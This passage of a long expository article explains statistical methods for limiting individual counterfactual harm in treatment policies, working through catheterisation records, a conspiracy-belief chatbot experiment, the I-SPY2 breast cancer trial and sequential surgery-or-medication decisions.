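In the other direction, how much harm average safety allows depends on the type of outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean of D is the benefit rate minus the harm rate, so average safety requires the harm rate to be no higher than the benefit rate. Since nobody is both harmed and helped, the two rates add up to at most 1, and the harm rate can be at most one half. The exchange reaches that limit. Requiring an average gain of at least g lowers the limit to (1 − g)/2. Even a policy that raises survival by 20 percentage points could therefore harm 40% of patients while benefiting the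 other 60%.

For continuous outcomes, the harm rate can come as close to one as you like. If 99 of 100 patients each lose a tenth of a symptom-free day and the last gains 10 days, the group gains a tenth of a day in total, even though 99% are worse off. The rate can't reach one, because the mean would then fall.

These widespread losses have to be small. Let M be the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes. Nobody gains more than M, so if 99% of people lose, the average gain over the population is at most M/100. Under average safety, the harm size can't exceed M/100 either. By the same reasoning, the harm size can't exceed M times the share who gain or M times the share who lose, so it is never above M/2. The exchange reaches this limit as well.

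A limit on the harm rate also limits how far the average can fall. Suppose a policy harms at most a share δ of people. Each of them loses at most M and nobody else loses anything, so the mean falls by at most δM. If the outcome is the number of symptom-free days in a 30-day month, a 5% limit means the average can fall by at most 1.5 days. It falls by that much if 5% of patients go from 30 symptom-free days to none and nobody gains. When the outcome is survival, the same limit would allow up to five more deaths per hundred patients, so a cautious policymaker may want to limit both the harm rate and the fall in the average.

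The inequality also implies that if the mean falls, the policy must harm a share of people at least as large as the fall divided by M. For survival, M is 1, which gives the lower bound p0 − p1 from the drug trial.

### The case for averages

Average criteria are much more practical than the harm rate because a policymaker can estimate them without assuming a coupling and can check them later. If Dane County raised the threshold to 6 points, it could keep the old threshold for a random half of new cases and compare violent crime and bail decisions between the halves. That would test the extrapolation the guarantee depends on. But a trial of any size would still leave open how many arrestees did worse under the new threshold than they would have under the old one.

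A public authority that cares equally about everyone may think the exchange of jobs leaves things as good as before, since the same number of people are employed. That view is reasonable if nobody has a claim to the outcome they would have had under the old rule. It is harder to defend to someone who loses a job because the county changed its policy, especially when the average gain is zero.

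## Heart catheterisation: choosing whom to treat under a limit on harm

A policymaker who doesn't want one person's gain to make up for another's loss can limit the harm rate and look for the best policy within that limit. Researchers have tried this on the records of 5,735 intensive care patients, 2,184 of whom had right heart catheterisation within 24 hours of admission. In this diagnostic procedure, a doctor passes a catheter into the pulmonary artery. Of all 5,735 patients, 1,918 died within 30 days.

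Connors and colleagues published the data in 1996 and caused a controversy by finding that the procedure raised mortality on average. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) estimates the increase at 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Some patients may still gain, because what doctors learn from the catheter can lead to life-saving treatment. Doctors chose who had the procedure, so every result from these data depends on the assumption that the records include everything that affected both that choice and survival.

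### The best policy within the limit

Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, look for the policy that maximises expected survival while keeping the harm rate at or below a limit such as 5%. Their baseline is that no one receives a catheter, so withholding one never counts as harm, even when a patient's own doctors would have used one and saved her. Scauda and colleagues avoid this by using a baseline in which patients already receive different treatments.

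Suppose for now that the harm rate is known in every group of patients with the same features. Groups with a negative average effect should go untreated, and groups with a positive effect and no harm should be treated. The limit matters only for groups in which the procedure saves more patients than it kills but does kill some. Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy treats such a group if its average effect is more than β times its harm rate, or equivalently if its benefit rate is more than (1 + β) times its harm rate, where β is just high enough to keep the total harm within the limit. The doctor who subtracts a multiple of the harm rate from the average effect uses the same rule, except that here the limit determines the multiple.

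Whether a group is treated therefore depends on who else is in the population. In an invented example, two groups of equal size make up the population. The procedure saves 20% of group A and kills 4%, and it saves 12% of group B and kills 6%. Treating A harms 2% of all patients, and treating B harms 3%. Under a 3% limit, the best policy treats only A, because treating A saves more patients and harms fewer. If A were replaced by patients who gain nothing from the procedure, the best policy under the same limit would treat B.

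### When the harm rate is unknown

In practice nobody knows these harm rates. In *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) formalised the problem with principal strata, groups defined by both potential outcomes together, like the four types of patient in Mueller and Pearl's example. They derived a new upper bound on the share of people a policy harms, and learned a policy from estimates of its utility and of that bound. According to Jin and Egami, the method assumes that a person's two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated.

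Wu and colleagues offer three strategies that differ in how much they assume about this coupling. The pessimistic strategy assumes nothing about it and uses the Fréchet upper bound from the drug example. If p0 and p1 are a group's survival rates without and with the procedure, this bound is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1.

The conservative strategy uses the same bound but caps it, for instance at the level that only a tenth of patients exceed, so it may undercount harm among those patients. Wu and colleagues describe this as keeping the harm rate within the limit with 90% probability, which is less exact because a given policy has one harm rate, and that rate is either within the limit or not.

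For the remaining strategy, experts supply a minimum for ρ, the correlation between the two potential outcomes within a group. The harm rate is then at most

p0(1 − p1) − ρ√(p0(1 − p0)p1(1 − p1)),

or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0 only the first term is left, which is also the harm rate if the two outcomes are independent. Wu and colleagues consider a positive correlation plausible in medicine, because a patient's underlying health affects her chances under either treatment.

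### A limit that blocks a beneficial treatment

Suppose all patients have the same recorded features, and 60% survive without the procedure and 70% with it. The highest possible harm rate depends on the assumption:

| Assumption about the two outcomes | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Correlation of at least 0 | 18% |
| Correlation of at least 0.1 | 16% |

With a 5% limit, the pessimistic strategy treats nobody, and 60 of every 100 patients survive instead of 70. (A policy that could choose patients at random would treat one in six.) The data are also compatible with a harm rate of zero, in which case the limit causes ten more deaths per hundred patients without preventing any harm. The limit also rules out treatment under the other two assumptions. Treatment would be allowed only if an expert judged the correlation to be at least 0.58, and the highest value possible with these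 survival rates is 0.80.

The harm rate can reach 30% only if no patient would die both with and without catheterisation, which is hard to believe of an intensive care unit. Wu and colleagues make the more general point that a group's harm rate reaches the Fréchet bound only if nobody in the group would survive either way or nobody would die either way.

If survival instead rises from 5% to 15%, the gain is again ten points, but the harm rate can be at most 5%, because no more than 5% would have lived untreated. The pessimistic strategy then treats everyone. A worst-case limit therefore restricts treatment most for patients whose chances of survival are close to even, because their records are consistent with the highest rates of unobserved harm.

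### What the limit cost in simulations and in intensive care

In simulations with 1,000 people each, a policy based only on average effects had a harm rate of 15%, and 56% of people had a good outcome. With a 5% limit on harm, the methods of Wu and colleagues lowered the harm rate to about 5% and the share with good outcomes to 52%. The strategy that used the experts' minimum correlation had the best results of those that respected the limit when that minimum was right, but its harm rate went slightly over the limit when the minimum was wrong.

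The fall in good outcomes from 56% to 52%, which Wu and colleagues call minor, cut the gain from treatment from six points to two, because half of the people in their simulation would have a good outcome without treatment. Harm also fell by two-thirds, so to the precision of these figures, applying the original policy to a random third of people would have done as well. The simulated people differ little in how much gain comes with each unit of harm, so careful selection could improve little on random selection.

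For the catheter records, Wu and colleagues estimate that past practice harmed between 5.5% and 7.9% of all patients, depending on the assumed coupling. Doctors catheterised 38% of patients. Under a 5% limit on harm, the pessimistic and conservative strategies treat a similar share, 38% to 40%, but select different patients than the doctors did, and their estimated survival is higher and estimated harm lower. The policy based on average effects treats 75% and goes well over the limit. Under a 2% limit, the pessimistic and conservative strategies treat far fewer patients, while the strategies that assume independence or a minimum correlation still treat a moderate number.

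These estimates need caution because survival models fitted to the same records both selected the patients and scored the result, which favours the learned policies over the doctors. The figure of 75% is also hard to reconcile with a procedure that raises mortality by 4.5 percentage points on average. If three-quarters of patients gain from it, the remaining quarter must lose more than 18 points of survival on average. The models may be wrong about who benefits, in which case the limit on harm also fails.

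### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Ben-Michael and colleagues assign a weight to harm instead of setting a limit on it. Saving a patient who would otherwise have died counts as 1, and causing the death of a patient who would otherwise have lived counts as −w. Patients whose outcome the procedure doesn't change count as zero, apart from any cost of the procedure itself. The utilities are asymmetric when w differs from 1. A w above 1 reflects the view that killing is worse than letting die, which they introduce with the trolley problem.

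If the procedure costs nothing, a group should be treated when its benefit rate is at least w times its harm rate. This has the same form as the rule under a harm limit, with w in place of 1 + β. Unlike β, w stays fixed, so group B's treatment no longer depends on group A.

The harm rate is still unknown, so Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with some alternative. The choice of alternative can change the decision. Take the patients whose survival rises from 60% to 70%, and let w be 1.5. Per hundred patients, treatment is worth 10 if it harms nobody, and 40 − 1.5 × 30 = −5 if it saves 40 and harms 30, the most possible. Treatment could therefore lose 5 compared with treating nobody, so a policymaker who wants to rule out any such loss withholds it. Regret is the loss compared with the best decision a fully informed doctor could make. It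 could reach 5 with treatment and 10 without, so a policymaker who minimises the largest regret treats.

Ben-Michael and colleagues first tried rules with two variables on the catheter records. With w = 1, the rule assigns the procedure to patients who have no do-not-resuscitate order and an estimated chance below 50% of surviving two months. When the comparison is with treating nobody, this cut-off falls as w rises, until no patient gets a catheter.

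The policies are small decision trees fitted to ten clinical variables. A policy that treats almost everyone could harm up to 30% of patients, and one that treats almost no one could deny up to 25% a procedure that would save them. With w = 1, the policy harms at most 6% but could fail to help over 18%, and its expected mortality is lower than at either extreme. Weighting harm heavily therefore raised the expected number of deaths, as Sarvet and Stensrud warn it can.

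### Which losses data can identify

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out when harm can be measured without bounds. They consider losses that depend on the decision and on all of a person's potential outcomes. They prove that, under the usual assumptions about the records, data determine the expected loss of every policy if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome.

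Harm is not additive because it depends on the product of a patient's two potential outcomes. With survival scored 1 and death 0, the harmed patients are those for whom Y(0) × (1 − Y(1)) equals 1. An additive loss could instead penalise treating anyone who would have survived untreated. This loss can be estimated from data because it requires only the survival rate without treatment, but it counts the patients a drug kills together with those who survive either way. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the first group makes up 21% of one sex and the second makes up 21% of the other, so the penalty would be the same for men and women.

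Koch and Imai also show that with only two actions, any additive loss ranks policies exactly as some ordinary loss based only on the observed outcome does. Suppose the loss includes a term for the outcome under the action not taken. Adding the same term for the outcome under the action taken gives a total that doesn't depend on the decision. Replacing the first term with minus the second therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So for a single yes-or-no treatment, a loss that accounts for harm either depends on the unknown coupling or reduces to standard decision theory.

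This no longer holds with three actions. Koch and Imai's example is a judge who can release an arrestee, release him under supervision or detain him. A penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime under a more lenient decision is additive, and it can lead to choices that no ordinary loss would produce. A penalty for releasing someone who offends but would not have offended under supervision again depends on the coupling.

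### A guarantee for the next person

The methods of Wu and colleagues keep harm within the limit only if their survival estimates are accurate. Jin and Egami's method, conformal policy learning, does not need this condition in randomised experiments. For a chosen level α, it guarantees a probability of at most α that the next person is treated but would have done better untreated. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any coupling. Among 1,000 new people, the expected number harmed is at most 1,000α.

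A policy that treats people at random with probability α also meets this guarantee. Only treated people can be harmed, so the harm rate cannot exceed the share treated, even if the treatment harms everyone who gets it. The guarantee limits harm as a share of all people, so the risk among those treated can be much higher than α. A useful method must therefore treat many more people than the random policy while keeping to the same limit.

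Jin and Egami do this by testing, for each new person, the hypothesis that treatment would harm her. Someone harmed by the treatment does badly with it and well without it, so the method marks as suspect every treated person in the experiment with a bad outcome and every untreated person with a good one. These suspects include everyone who would be harmed, along with many who would not. For each kind of person, the method uses only the arm of the experiment expected to have fewer suspects, which corresponds to taking the smaller of the two numbers in the Fréchet bound.

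It then ranks people by their estimated average effect divided by their highest possible harm rate. Among records not used for fitting, it counts the suspects who rank at least as high as the new person, adds one, and divides by the total number of these records plus one. She is eligible for treatment if the result is at most α. With 199 such records and α = 5%, she is eligible if no more than nine suspects rank at least as high as she does. Poor estimates worsen the ranking, so the policy may help fewer people, but the limit on harm still holds because she comes from the same population as the people in the records.

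That last condition is essential, and the method also requires a yes-or-no outcome and known treatment probabilities. For records such as the catheter data, where doctors chose the treatment, the guarantee is approximate and holds in large samples if either the model of the doctors' choices or the model of outcomes is right. In simulations where both were wrong, harm could moderately exceed the limit. Even in an experiment, the limit applies to the probability of harm averaged over possible datasets and people, so an unlucky dataset can produce a policy whose harm exceeds the limit.

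Jin and Egami's other simulations used the coupling with the most harm. Their method stayed close to its 10% limit, while Li and colleagues' 2023 method far exceeded it. This was a severe test for a method that assumes no negative correlation, and Wu and colleagues would regard such a coupling as extreme.

Jin and Egami also apply the method to an experiment in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to an AI chatbot. The chatbot argued against the theory with the treated group and kept to a neutral conversation with the control group. Success meant a belief score below 50 afterwards. A person is harmed if the neutral conversation would have brought her score below 50 and the argument would not. The limit on harm was 2.5%, and they set aside 667 people for the evaluation.

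| Policy | People treated | Estimated success | Estimated upper bound on harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Conformal policy learning | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |

The method kept most of the benefit and treated almost 40 times as many people as the random policy. It is less clear whether the limit was worth imposing. The 3.9% harm figure for treating everyone has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the true value may not exceed the 2.5% limit. If the estimates are right, leaving 62 people untreated spared at most about ten from harm and led to about 13 fewer successes overall.

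## The I-SPY2 breast cancer trial: harm measured against the treatment people already get

The catheter and chatbot studies limited harm relative to a baseline of treating nobody. But a new policy usually replaces one under which people already get treatment, often different treatments for different people. Scauda and colleagues extend harm limits to such baselines and try the method on data from I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial with many treatment arms.

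### The same lottery, drawn twice

Suppose a treatment helps everyone who gets it, but a clinic has enough for only half of its patients and chooses who gets it by lottery. If the clinic draws the lottery again, each patient still has a one in two chance of treatment, so the policy and the average outcome stay the same. But half of the patients who had the treatment, a quarter of all patients, lose it and are worse off.

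If the clinic had kept the first draw, it would have harmed nobody. If it had swapped the treated and untreated patients, it would have harmed half of the patients. In all three cases half get the treatment, so the treatment probabilities under the old and new policies don't determine the harm.

Scauda and colleagues therefore describe a change of policy by a transition rule, κ(z′ | z, x), which is the probability that a person with features x who now gets treatment z will get treatment z′ under the new policy. Keeping the first draw means κ(z | z, x) = 1 for everyone, and drawing again means every transition has probability one half. If the baseline gives everyone the same treatment, z has only one value and the transition rule is an ordinary policy.

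For a patient with a chronic illness, z is the drug she takes now. For a one-off treatment, z is what the old policy would have given her, and if that policy assigned treatments at random, nobody knows z until someone draws it. A patient who loses a treatment she already has seems to have a stronger complaint than one who would have received it by chance under the old policy, but the formula counts both the same way.

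The method also assumes that among people with the same features, current treatment is unrelated to how they would respond. This holds when a lottery assigns treatment but can fail badly when people choose for themselves. For Mueller and Pearl's men, the assumption implies that giving the drug to the 30% who refuse it would kill at most 21% of that group, or about 6% of all men. The true figure is 21% of all men.

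### Gain per unit of harm

Let Y(Z) be a person's outcome with their current treatment and Y(Z′) their outcome with the new one. The policymaker looks for the transition rule that

- maximises the expected value of Y(Z′),
- while keeping the expected value of h(Y(Z′) − Y(Z)) at or below a limit B under every coupling considered possible.

The function h measures a person's loss and is zero for anyone who doesn't lose. If h is the size of the loss, the limit applies to the harm size, which equals the harm rate for a yes-or-no outcome.

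Each combination of features and current treatment gets a priority score, which is the average gain from moving people with those features to the best treatment for them, divided by the largest harm the move could do. The policymaker moves people in order of this score, highest first, until the harm reaches the limit, and may move only part of the last group. Scauda and colleagues prove that with two treatments this procedure is optimal for any such measure of harm and any set of couplings. The procedure can also take people off a treatment that is worse for them on average.

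Suppose the outcome is yes-or-no, with success rate p on the current arm and p\* on the best arm. If the policymaker assumes nothing about the coupling between the two potential outcomes, the score is (p\* − p) / min(p, 1 − p\*). If she assumes they are not negatively correlated, the denominator becomes p(1 − p\*).

Scauda and colleagues illustrate the scores with two groups of people and three arms, numbered 0 to 2. The six combinations of group and arm are equally common. Arm 1 is best for group 1 and arm 2 is best for group 2, which leaves four combinations to rank:

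| Group and current arm | Success now | Success on best arm | Average gain | Largest possible harm | Score, no assumption | Score, no negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, arm 0 | 15% | 65% | 50 points (1st) | 15% | 3.33 (3rd) | 9.5 (2nd) |
| Group 1, arm 2 | 20% | 65% | 45 points (2nd) | 20% | 2.25 (4th) | 6.4 (4th) |
| Group 2, arm 0 | 55% | 95% | 40 points (3rd) | 5% | 8.00 (1st) | 14.5 (1st) |
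| Group 2, arm 1 | 65% | 95% | 30 points (4th) | 5% | 6.00 (2nd) | 9.2 (3rd) |

Group 1 gains more on average, but group 2 ranks first under the score without assumptions. Only 5% of group 2 fail on their best arm, so switching to that arm can harm at most 5% of them.

The order in which people move matters when the limit on harm is tight. Suppose the new policy may harm at most 2.5% of the whole population. A policymaker who starts with the largest average gain moves the people in group 1 who are on arm 0, which uses up the limit and raises overall success by 8.3 percentage points. A policymaker who follows the assumption-free score moves everyone in group 2 to arm 2 and can still move a third of those people in group 1, which raises overall success by 14.4 points. At a limit of 7.5% or more, everyone can move and the order no longer matters.

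The score also ranks people who succeed 55% or 65% of the time above people who succeed 15% of the time. Scauda and colleagues compare their ranking with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, a standard for judging inequalities by their effect on the least advantaged. Their limit protects those whom the change would make worse off, who are not necessarily the worst off. They call the two concerns complementary, but the two conflict in this example, because a policymaker who gives priority to the worst off would start with group 1.

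A policymaker can also assume a minimum odds ratio between the two potential outcomes. An odds ratio of 1 means they are independent, and higher values mean that people who would do well on one arm would tend to do well on the other. Scauda and colleagues prefer this to the correlation that Wu and colleagues ask experts for, because the success rates limit the possible correlations but not the possible odds ratios.

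### When to move people straight to the best arm

With three or more treatments, a policymaker can also move people to an arm that is better than their current one but not the best. This often does more harm than moving them to the best arm, even though it seems more cautious. Moving a group 2 patient from arm 0 to arm 1 raises her chance of success by 10 percentage points and could harm up to 35% of such patients, while moving her to arm 2 raises it by 40 points and could harm at most 5%.

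In group 1, moving people from arm 0 to arm 2 gains 5 points and could harm 15% of them. The policymaker could get the same 5 points by moving a tenth of them to arm 1 and leaving the rest where they are, which would harm at most 1.5% of the group.

Scauda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some optimal rule only leaves people on their current arm or moves them directly to the best one, which they call leapfrogging. The result requires that the harm of a combined change never exceed the sum of the harms of its parts, which is true of both the harm rate and the harm size. The best arm must also dominate the others, meaning that people are at least as likely to reach any given outcome level on it as on any other arm. For a yes-or-no outcome, the arm with the highest success rate always dominates. The theorem makes no assumption about the coupling, and it also extends to some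 restricted sets of couplings.

Without dominance, an intermediate treatment can be the right choice. In a counterexample by Scauda and colleagues, everyone starts on treatment 0 and outcomes range from 0 to 2:

| Treatment | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current) | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 1.2 |

Treatment 2 has the best average but doesn't dominate treatment 1, which never leads to an outcome of 0. If everyone moves to treatment 1, 30% of people drop from 2 to 1, so the harm size is 0.3. If everyone moves to treatment 2, up to 30% could drop from 2 to 0, for a harm size of 0.6. Under a limit of 0.3, the policymaker can move everyone to treatment 1, for an average of 1.0, or move half of the people to treatment 2, for an average of 0.9.

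Dominance is hard to satisfy for outcomes such as survival time or blood pressure. Scauda and colleagues show that if outcomes follow a normal distribution in every arm, dominance requires the same spread in each. A drug that works very well for some patients and poorly for others would usually have a wider spread of outcomes than the drug it replaces. The theorem doesn't cover such a drug, even though policymakers are especially likely to want a harm limit for it.

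### Ten arms before breast cancer surgery

I-SPY2 is an ongoing trial of drugs that patients with high-risk, early-stage breast cancer take before surgery. *Redefining breast cancer subtypes to guide treatment prioritization and maximize response* (Wolf, Yau and colleagues, 2022) provides the data, which cover 987 patients in ten arms. The 210 patients in the control arm received standard treatment, and the nine experimental arms have 44 to 134 patients each. The outcome is pathologic complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remains in the breast or lymph nodes. Patients who achieve it have excellent long-term outcomes.

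The trial assigns 20% of patients to the control arm and favours the other arms that currently seem most effective for similar tumours, according to *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*. The baseline is therefore random assignment among ten treatments, with probabilities that change as results come in.

Scauda and colleagues divide patients into four subtypes by whether their tumours are positive for hormone receptors (HR) and for a protein called HER2. Tumours that are negative for both are called triple-negative. Some arms have no patients of certain subtypes, which leaves 28 combinations of arm and subtype. In four of these, the arm is already the best one for the subtype, and the other 24 need ranking.

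Two of the 24 show how much the ranking depends on the score. The immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab had the highest response rate in two subtypes, with 19 of 29 triple-negative patients and 12 of 40 HR-positive, HER2-negative patients responding. For comparison, 16 of 48 triple-negative patients responded to ganitumab, and 6 of 48 HR-positive, HER2-negative patients responded to ganetespib. Putting these raw rates into the formulas gives:

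| Move to pembrolizumab | Average gain | Largest possible harm | Score, no assumption | Score, no negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative, from ganitumab | 32 points | 33% | 0.97 | 2.8 |
| HR-positive, HER2-negative, from ganetespib | 17.5 points | 12.5% | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Triple-negative patients should switch treatments first if the ranking is by average gain. If nothing is known about how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related, the other patients should switch first, because so few of them respond to ganetespib that few can lose by giving it up. If those outcomes are assumed not to be negatively correlated, the triple-negative patients should again switch first.

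Scauda and colleagues compare rankings of all 24 combinations using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking by average gain has a rank correlation of 0.83 with ranking by the score calculated assuming no negative correlation, and 0.61 with ranking by the score calculated without assumptions. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on the order of about 92% of pairs in the first case and 80% in the second.

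These figures were calculated as if the estimated response rates were exact, although one combination has only four patients and the largest has 94. To measure the uncertainty, Scauda and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials with known response rates and the real sample sizes. On average, the rankings from these trials recovered only about half of the true top three or top six combinations. Chance would recover an eighth of the top three and a quarter of the top six, so the rankings are better than chance but still a weak basis for withdrawing a drug.

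Scauda and colleagues therefore also sort the combinations into tiers, ranking one above another only if its score is higher with more than 70% probability. Under average gain and under the score that assumes no negative correlation, the only combination in the top tier is triple-negative patients in the control arm. Under the score without assumptions, the top tier has three combinations. They suggest that regulators could use such tiers, together with clinical review, to discontinue some treatments for some subtypes. But 70% is a low threshold, and they state that their analysis only illustrates the scores and "should not be used as clinical advice". One reason is that the odds of assignment depended on finer biomarkers and on the stage of the trial, so the patients in two arms may differ even within a subtype.

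Finer biomarkers can also change the harm bounds. Wolf and colleagues report that 89% of triple-negative patients whose tumours showed signs of immune activity responded to pembrolizumab. Moving these patients to the drug could therefore harm at most 11% of them, compared with up to 33% of all triple-negative patients moved from ganitumab. The 89% is uncertain because only 29 triple-negative patients received pembrolizumab.

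The analysis also leaves out side effects, because the method measures benefit and harm on a single outcome. According to *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2025), rising response rates have helped shift attention toward drugs that work equally well with fewer adverse effects. In I-SPY2.2, a later form of the trial, patients who respond early can go straight to surgery, while the others receive further treatment. The transition rule covers only one change of treatment, so a sequence like this needs another approach. One example is that of Li and colleagues, who judge harm at each decision.

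### Small harms over repeated updates

Scauda and colleagues expect regulators to repeat the process as data accumulate and new treatments appear. Each update would have its own harm limit, with the policy from the previous update as its baseline.

Let Y₀ be a person's outcome under the original policy and Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₖ the outcomes the same person would have under each later policy. The total change from Y₀ to Yₖ is the sum of the changes at each update. Gains at some updates can only offset losses at others, so the person's total loss is no larger than the sum of the separate losses:

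max{0, Y₀ − Yₖ} ≤ max{0, Y₀ − Y₁} + max{0, Y₁ − Y₂} + … + max{0, Yₖ₋₁ − Yₖ}

Averaged over everyone, the harm size of the final policy compared with the original is at most the sum of the harm sizes of the updates. The same is true of the harm rate, because anyone worse off under the final policy than under the original must have been made worse off by at least one update.

The total harm can equal the sum of the harms from each update if each one harms different people and no later update makes up their losses. Suppose every update saves 3% of patients and kills 2% who would otherwise have lived. Survival rises by one percentage point each time, so each update is safe on average, and after ten updates survival is up by 10 points. Yet up to 20% of patients could die who would have lived under the original policy. Requiring that no update worsen the average outcome ensures that the whole series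 doesn't worsen it either, but limiting individual harm at each update doesn't keep the total harm within that limit.

A similar problem arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and drug C is slightly worse than drug B, C may be much worse than A even though each drug passed its trial. *A victim of its own progress*, a review of migraine trials, calls this "bio-creep" and recommends basing the permitted loss partly on the older drug's original placebo-controlled trials. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software and found that accuracy often declined gradually under simple approval rules that did not control errors across the whole series of updates.

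*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) discusses software remedies that could also be used for harm limits. One is to set a budget for the whole series of updates, so a policymaker who accepts 5% harm in total could allow five updates of 1% each. Another is to compare every version with a fixed reference.

Comparing with a fixed reference can give a much tighter bound on harm than adding the bounds for each change. If group 2 in the three-arm example moves from arm 0 to arm 1 and later to arm 2, the worst-case harms of the two moves are 35% and 5%, which add up to 40%. Comparing arm 0 directly with arm 2 shows that at most 5% can end up worse off than under arm 0. This comparison requires success rates for arm 0 that still apply to current patients.

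A fixed reference also misses some losses. If one update raises a patient's symptom-free days from 10 to 18 and the next lowers them to 12, she loses 6 of those days in the second update but is still better off than under the original policy. A policymaker who wants to protect what people have now, as well as what they had at the start, needs to compare each new policy with both the current policy and the original one.

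### The risk to one patient

Even with a single update, we can infer little about the risk to any one patient from a limit on harm in the population. Scauda and colleagues concede that their limit "does not guarantee that every individual or subgroup is protected from harm," and the same is true of Jin and Egami's guarantee.

In the three-arm example with a limit of 2.5%, the policymaker moves a third of the people in group 1 who are on arm 0. For each person moved, the chance of harm could be as high as 15%, six times the limit. The population figure is lower because it also includes everyone who stays on their current arm and everyone in group 2.

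A policymaker could set a separate limit for each group. Scauda and colleagues note that such limits are computationally feasible, but that ranking by a single score would then generally no longer give the best policy. Separate limits can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Under a 5% limit within each group and current arm, everyone in group 2 could still move to arm 2, but at least two-thirds of the people in group 1 who are on arm 0 would have to stay there, with a 15% chance of success instead of 65%.

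## Surgery or medication at two visits: harm counted decision by decision

A patient with a chronic illness faces a series of decisions, and a limit on the harm from one change of treatment does not specify how to count harm over the series. The simplest way is to judge each decision separately, by comparing the immediate outcomes of two actions for the same person in the same state. Li and colleagues do this by taking the harm rate that Kallus uses for one choice between two treatments and extending it to repeated choices among any number of actions.

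In the opening example, four patients each see a doctor twice, and the doctor chooses surgery or medication at each visit. All four patients are in one state at the first visit and in another at the second. Surgery at the first visit gives outcomes that sum to 18 across the patients. At the second visit, the sum is 12 with surgery and 11 with medication. The policy with the highest total assigns surgery to everyone at both visits, which gives 30.

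Li and colleagues count an operation as harmful if the same patient would have done better at that visit with medication. By this count, operating at both visits has an average harm rate of 1/2. Operating only at the first visit lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate to 1/4.

These rates are averages over the two visits. Medication can't count as harmful because it is the baseline for surgery, so the entire 1/4 comes from the first visit. Surgery must harm two of the four patients at each visit. Replacing the second operation with medication loses a quarter of a point per patient but avoids two harmful operations.

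### Harm relative to an action or to a policy

For people in state x, the harm rate of action a relative to a reference action a′ is

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | state x),

where Y(a) is the outcome at this visit only. Li and colleagues call this action-relative harm. They also define a "harm value", which is the harm size for a single decision.

Policy-relative harm uses a baseline policy's action as the reference. If the new policy chooses surgery in state x and the baseline policy would choose medication there, the harm rate is that of surgery relative to medication. If both would choose the same action, the harm rate is zero. Despite its name, this measure compares two actions in one state, which is the state the patient has reached under the new policy, even if the baseline policy would never have brought her there.

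The definition assumes that both policies choose a definite action in each state. If the baseline policy doesn't, the analyst also needs a rule like the transition rule of Scauda and colleagues, which links each patient's old treatment to her new one.

### Choosing the reference action

Li and colleagues describe the reference action in several ways, and the differences matter.

Their formal definition makes the reference the action that is worse on average. The reference can then vary from state to state, and the analyst has to estimate which action is better before measuring any harm. In a state where medication is better on average, surgery is the reference, so by definition it harms nobody, even the patients it injures. The only reason for the learner to avoid surgery in that state is its lower average outcome.

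Elsewhere, Li and colleagues rank the actions beforehand by severity or cost, from surgery through chemotherapy to conservative medication for cancer, and from expulsion through detention to tutoring for a student who misbehaves. This version reflects the worry that drastic measures can make things worse. They cite a follow-up study of early prostate cancer in which surgery did not improve survival and made many patients' quality of life worse. But under such a ranking, choosing the mildest action never counts as harm, just as withholding a catheter didn't under Wu and colleagues' baseline. Li and colleagues use a single fixed reference of this kind in their analysis of HIV treatment.

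They also allow harm to be measured against a baseline policy. If that policy is the observed one, taking surgery away from someone who now gets it can count as harm.

With more than two actions, whether a treatment counts as harmful can depend heavily on the reference. *Counterfactual Harm*, the paper that argues against the counterfactual definition, invents an example about latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one-sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have the latent disease. Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with tuberculosis that resists even strong antibiotics. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the rest with tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics. The paper ranks death as the worst outcome, followed by the strongly resistant disease, the less resistant disease, the latent disease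 and the two kinds of cure.

Strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds compared with no treatment. A clinic that used its current treatment as the reference could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, meeting a 50% limit on harm at each switch. If the six outcomes score 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, so comparing averages doesn't identify a reference.

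### An outcome with a penalty for harm

To make a learner take harm into account, Li and colleagues subtract a penalty from each outcome:

R = Y(a) − β × HR(x; a, a′)

They then look for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of R. The number β is how much outcome the policymaker would give up to avoid one certain harm. At the second visit in the four-patient example, surgery averages 3 points per patient and harms half of them, so its adjusted average is 3 − β/2. Medication averages 2.75 and has no penalty. The doctor should therefore switch to medication if β is above 0.5.

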